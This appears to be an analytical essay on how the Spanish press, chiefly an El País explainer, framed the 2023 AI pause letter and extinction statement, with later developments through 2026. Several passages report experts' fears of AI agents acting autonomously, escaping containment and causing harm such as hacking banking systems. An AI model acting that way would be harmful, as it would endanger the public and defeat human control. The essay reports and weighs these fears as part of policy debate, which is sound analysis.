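Helena Matute, a professor of psychology at Deusto University in Bilbao, thought existential risk had "nothing to do" with the debate about consciousness and intelligence. This answers part of Browning's objection, since a machine can do damage whether or not it has a mind. She said people who wanted to discuss only the risks they already found obvious were "avoiding the problem". She wanted global agreements soon to minimise "all the risks", and didn't understand why some people thought they were entitled to decide which ones governments could regulate.

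Michael Osborne, a professor of AI at Oxford, denied that the warnings were a distraction. He said his goal in highlighting existential threats was "the exact opposite of trying to rule out short-term harm". He wanted to show how little anyone was doing to govern a technology that a few "opaque and powerful" companies already controlled.

That puts Osborne much closer to Timnit Gebru than to Sam Altman on policy. OpenAI wanted to spare existing systems new burdens, but Osborne thought even those systems had too little governance. An audit that makes a company reveal how its model works can help with both kinds of danger. But his reply is about his intentions and doesn't address the charge that the campaign was a distraction in effect. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give him some support on that point, at least for ordinary readers.

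### What other signatories told two students

Struckman and Kupiec asked a larger group much the same question El País asked. In the spring of 2023 they wrote to the first hundred signatories of the pause letter with public email addresses, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, while others answered through online forms. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

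Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said. Most interviewees mentioned job losses, and others worried about misinformation, fraud, the treatment of poorly paid data workers or the concentration of power. They shared a belief that AI was developing too fast and a wish to make developers, regulators or the public pay attention.

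The students admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and they deliberately approached more people from MIT. But they explain how they found their respondents, so their evidence is easier to judge than the explainer's. Their findings also qualify Pérez Colomé's picture of thousands of researchers who wanted a pause and a close watch on existential risk, because a signature on the pause letter was poor evidence of either belief.

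The two inquiries agree about speed and ignorance. They differ most over extinction, probably partly because of timing. The students conducted their interviews before the extinction statement existed. Pérez Colomé wrote just after it came out, and he drew on his eight academics to answer what would follow if the fears were justified. Saffiotti, who took part in both inquiries, told the students that he had hoped to alert politicians and the public to the "uncontrolled development and use" of language models.

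### Bengio and Hinton, then and now

Yoshua Bengio signed both the letter and the statement, but his reasons for signing the letter were closer to those of the students' interviewees than the statement might suggest. He explained them in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his website. He would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind. Machines could now pass for people in conversation, and others could exploit this for political manipulation. He also feared that power would become concentrated in a few people, companies or countries, and that competition after ChatGPT would push companies to abandon openness and caution.

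Bengio did not think GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He thought the more likely danger was what people might do with such tools, through malice or carelessness. He also distanced himself from much of what others had written about humanity's long-term future. He wanted to weigh every risk by its size and probability, as in the sum above, but stressed that distant risks are more uncertain and that harm to people alive today is "much more tangible". He had little hope that the letter would persuade the companies, but he thought society should accept some slowdown for the sake of safety, and pointed out that it already regulates aviation, drugs and cars.

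By 2026 Bengio was more worried about the machines themselves. In 2025 he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a safer kind of advanced AI, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars. That month, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he named autonomous action by AI agents as the central threat and called for treaties like those on nuclear weapons. He described the destruction of humanity as "an extreme" and said an attack that only shut down a banking system would still be very serious.

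Hinton told the BBC in September that he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, and later 10 to 20, but that it might now be ten years or less, 凤凰网科技 reported. On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a new open letter. According to Constantin, the signatories want an international body that would write containment rules for models capable of hacking and record every containment failure. Their request is narrower than the pause letter's and more concrete than the extinction statement's.

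## How the article framed the dispute for Spanish readers

The explainer's headline is a question about motives, namely why people who had promoted AI were now signing so many "doomsday manifestos". In the first sentence, Pérez Colomé writes that the world already had plenty of apocalyptic visions and now has another. He raises sincere belief only in his fifth and last question, where he introduces it as a reason "we mustn't ignore".

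The English version is a translation, so phrases such as "sudden bombast" and "exaggerated manifestos" may reflect the translator's word choice more than Pérez Colomé's. The order and length of the article's parts and the choice of people quoted are safer evidence of how he framed the dispute, because translators rarely change them.

### Order and proportion

Leaving out headings and embedded tweets, the five answers come to about 2,050 words.

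| Question | Words | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What needs regulating? | 233 | LeCun, Altman |
| 2. Why so many manifestos? | 132 | The Future of Life Institute, in an email |
| 3. Is it a smokescreen? | 460 | Altman and two colleagues, in OpenAI's post; Browning |
| 4. Does the old story about the end of the world apply? | 342 | Gebru, Torres |
| 5. What if the fears are justified? | 880 | Eight academics who signed; Browning |

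The first four answers take up 57% of the total length and the fifth takes up 43%. About 90 words of the fifth answer cover Jake Browning's doubts, so the case for taking the warnings seriously makes up 39% of the total.

The article quotes eight academic signatories and only four critics (Yann LeCun, Browning, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres), but it gives the critics more space. They have about 440 words of direct quotation to the signatories' 390, or roughly 110 words each compared with 50. Browning is quoted at greater length than the two most quoted signatories combined. He is also the only person quoted in both halves of the article, so he can answer the signatories where they appear, but no academic signatory appears in the first four parts to answer Gebru or Torres. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, and the introduction quotes his warning to Congress, but in the five answers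 Pérez Colomé quotes him only where his words help the critics.

The long final part makes up for some of this. It gives the names, jobs and reasons of eight people, and it ends with a signatory. But it comes after more than 1,100 words on why the warnings might be premature, self-serving or borrowed from an old myth, and many people don't finish long articles. Someone who stopped after the fourth answer would know why critics distrusted the signatories but almost nothing about why anyone had signed.

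A bigger problem is that the fifth answer is about different people. The headline is a question about those who "pushed for" AI, and the suspicion in the first four parts falls mostly on company chiefs. The defence comes from academics, among them an astrophysicist, a lawyer and an economist, and their sincerity is very weak evidence of Altman's. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create the technology, fit the headline much better. Pérez Colomé names both but quotes neither on his reasons.

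Pérez Colomé could have found Hinton's views in his own newspaper. El País had interviewed Hinton a few weeks earlier, and its 30 May news report drew on that interview. Hinton said that computers probably learn more efficiently than brains do, and that AI would overtake human intelligence in five to 20 years. He explained that evolution gave people built-in goals, such as avoiding injury, eating and reproducing, but that artificial minds do not necessarily come with any. He cared about whether people could make sure that the machines had goals that benefit us. A paragraph on this in the explainer would have answered the headline more directly than the eight academics do.

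### Brussels, Madrid and Bilbao

The explainer discusses Europe mostly in the smokescreen section. Pérez Colomé follows Altman's tour of European capitals and his threat to leave the EU, mentions reports that OpenAI was now looking for a European headquarters, and describes Brussels as "more focused on the here and now". The article mentions the US Congress only as the place where Altman testified. This gave readers in Spain a reason to care about a dispute that had taken place mostly in English, since the law at stake would apply to them.

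The article also gave readers a side to support by presenting American companies as talking about the distant future while European officials deal with privacy, copyright and monopolies. The contrast is useful but too simple, because the AI Act ended up covering loss of control as well. Pérez Colomé doesn't mention Spain's part in the Act. On 1 July, four weeks after the article came out, Spain took over the EU Council presidency and with it the job of negotiating the Act for the member states.

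Pérez Colomé quotes 13 people by name, but only two work in Spain, Juan Pavón in Madrid and Helena Matute in Bilbao. Both signed, and Matute gets more space than any other signatory. The article quotes no critic from a Spanish institution. Three of the four critics work in the United States and Torres was in Germany, while all eight academic signatories are at European universities. Readers could conclude that worry about extinction was common among European professors and that those who objected to it were mostly in America.

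That would have been wrong about Spain, where researchers had been criticising the pause letter in the national press for two months.

### Three other Spanish accounts

One of those critics, Nuria Oliver (2023), had attacked the letter in El País itself, in a 3 May opinion piece titled *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*. Oliver is a computer scientist and the scientific director of ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish research institute. Like Torres, she traces the letter to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future. She says longtermists see progress as creating trillions of digital "post-humans" living in a vast simulation, and that this view lets them neglect poverty and inequality today as long as neither threatens that future.

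Her list of present harms is much longer than Browning's and includes the use of data without consent, low pay for workers who label data and correct AI systems, discrimination, opacity, carbon emissions, subliminal manipulation, invented content and the concentration of power in a few companies. To address these, she wants regulation, education and investment in AI that serves people, and the only person she quotes is Gandhi.

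Oliver makes two practical objections to the pause letter that are missing from the explainer. The first is that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 could do, so nobody could say which systems were "more powerful". This is a good objection, and the Future of Life Institute tried to meet it by proposing to measure computation instead. The second is that six months was far too short to work out how to govern AI, since Europe had already spent more than two years on the AI Act. Oliver is right about legislation, but the letter called for labs and outside experts to spend the six months on safety protocols, which they could write much faster than a parliament passes a law.

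She exaggerates when she says present harms are "noticeably absent" from the letter. One of its best-known lines asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth. El Mundo had printed that line in Spanish a month earlier.

Of the three reports, El Mundo's of 4 April, by Terrasa, focuses most on Spain. The paper commissioned a group of political satirists, United Unknown, to make fake photographs of the country's politicians. In one, the rival party leaders Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo laugh together at a bar, and in another Pablo Iglesias of the left-wing Podemos strolls arm in arm with Santiago Abascal of the far-right Vox. The group needed 48 hours and about 600 generated images to get three good ones. The pictures showed readers a danger they could judge for themselves, while the explainer doesn't give them a way to do the same for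 extinction.

Terrasa quotes researchers in Barcelona, Granada and Málaga, the Spanish physicist José Ignacio Latorre and an Argentine professor of AI. They talk about disinformation, lost jobs and the habit of handing decisions to machines. Óscar Cordón of the University of Granada compares worry about superintelligence with worry about overpopulation on Mars. Terrasa also includes the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who has warned about AI for two decades. He thinks a pause is far too little and expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth.

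El Mundo says in its headline that halting development is not the solution. Latorre wants to speed up lawmaking instead. Cristina Urdiales of the University of Málaga asks for at least a certification seal, pointing out that Canary Islands bananas have one and AI systems do not. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna whom Terrasa interviews separately, calls for independent audits and says that the letter's signatories are "part of the problem".

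Even Ulises Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, who signed, talks about truth, democracy and weak laws. He asks readers to imagine a Spanish Elon Musk who leaves a thousand uncertified cars around Madrid for anyone to drive, with or without a licence. Most signatories of the pause letter gave the two MIT students similar reasons.

In April, Cordón had already suggested that some of the corporations behind the pause letter might be losing the research race and want time to catch up. Two months later, the suspicion in the explainer was instead that the leaders of the race wanted to distract politicians. Both could be true, since the heads of the leading labs signed only the extinction statement. But if being behind and being ahead both count as motives for signing, almost any company's signature will look suspicious, which makes the suspicion less informative.

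The El País news report contains no suspicion. It quotes the extinction statement, Altman's Senate testimony, the pause letter and Hinton, but no critics. The risks it mentions are extinction, job losses, disinformation and machines that even their makers cannot control. It favours no remedy, but reports Altman's call to work together on the "downsides". Subscribers would have found the warnings alarming and uncontested if they read only this report, or thought them a cult's distraction if they read only Oliver. Of the four pieces, only the explainer quotes several people on each side and includes signatories' answers about what they meant, so despite its tilt it was the best single guide available to a Spanish reader.

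### The warnings and the Spanish press since 2023

The Future of Life Institute made a much more radical demand on 22 October 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Bengio, Hinton and Steve Wozniak signed again. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and five Nobel laureates among the other signatories. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's pause letter.

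None of the company chiefs who had signed the extinction statement is among those names, which fits Pérez Colomé's observation that they were willing to warn but not to stop. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute and has known the chief executives for years, offered an explanation in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He says they tell him privately that superintelligence is more or less inevitable and so dangerous that "only I can do it safely". This is hearsay from a campaigner, but it answers the explainer's headline better than either a smokescreen or simple sincerity does, because someone who believed it would both warn the public and keep building.

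Tegmark thinks a ban could work because the world gave up human cloning, which could also have been very profitable. The precedent is encouraging but loose, because companies can sell every model they build on the way to superintelligence, whereas partial progress toward a human clone gives them no clone to sell.

No article by Pérez Colomé about this statement or any later extinction warning has turned up, so there is no later framing to compare. He has kept writing about how technology affects people now. Reletter's *La tecnología que cambia vidas* lists issues of his weekly El País newsletter, including one on a creator of "strange Jesus Christs" and another on whether an Amazonian tribe is really addicted to pornography. In June 2026 the press digest of Spain's bishops, Conferencia Episcopal (2026), listed an article he wrote with Ignacio Zafra about what teenagers look at on their phones.

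In September 2026, other Spanish writers covered a new warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were heading at full speed towards a superintelligence able to improve itself. The technology commentator Enrique Dans titled his post on the news "the moment when Hinton began to be right". El Plural's *El apocalíptico mensaje de un ex investigador de OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026) includes Coxon's claim that AI could kill us all in its headline. The smokescreen argument fits Coxon badly, as it did Hinton, because he had left the companies that would supposedly benefit.

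The closest thing to a new version of the explainer is Diario Sabemos' *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial destruir a la humanidad?* (2026). Its headline is about whether AI can destroy humanity, while Pérez Colomé's was about why people were saying so. Diario Sabemos concludes that there are good reasons to demand controls, but no evidence that extinction is inevitable or will happen by a particular date. This is sensible, but it works better as a reply to Yudkowsky than to the extinction statement, which made neither claim.

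The older frames have survived too. In *El apocalipsis*, published in the magazine Letras Libres, the philosopher Antonio Diéguez (2026) places AI beside war, climate change and authoritarianism in a renewed story about the end of time, and hears Silicon Valley's magnates repeating Heidegger's remark that only a god can save us. His account takes up the explainer's fourth question again. *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026), in the Catalan daily Ara, returns to the complaint about distraction. It says a "low-intensity" extinction has been under way for some time while some people debate how to avoid the apocalypse "in capital letters".

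Another Ara article, *Will AI lead us to extinction?*, presents Yudkowsky as more than the extreme case El Mundo described. His movement never won over the general public, but he introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. Hassabis, Legg and Altman all signed the extinction statement. Before their companies were famous, some of AI's builders were already close to people who feared the technology, but the explainer's headline makes it sound as if the builders suddenly became afraid in 2023.
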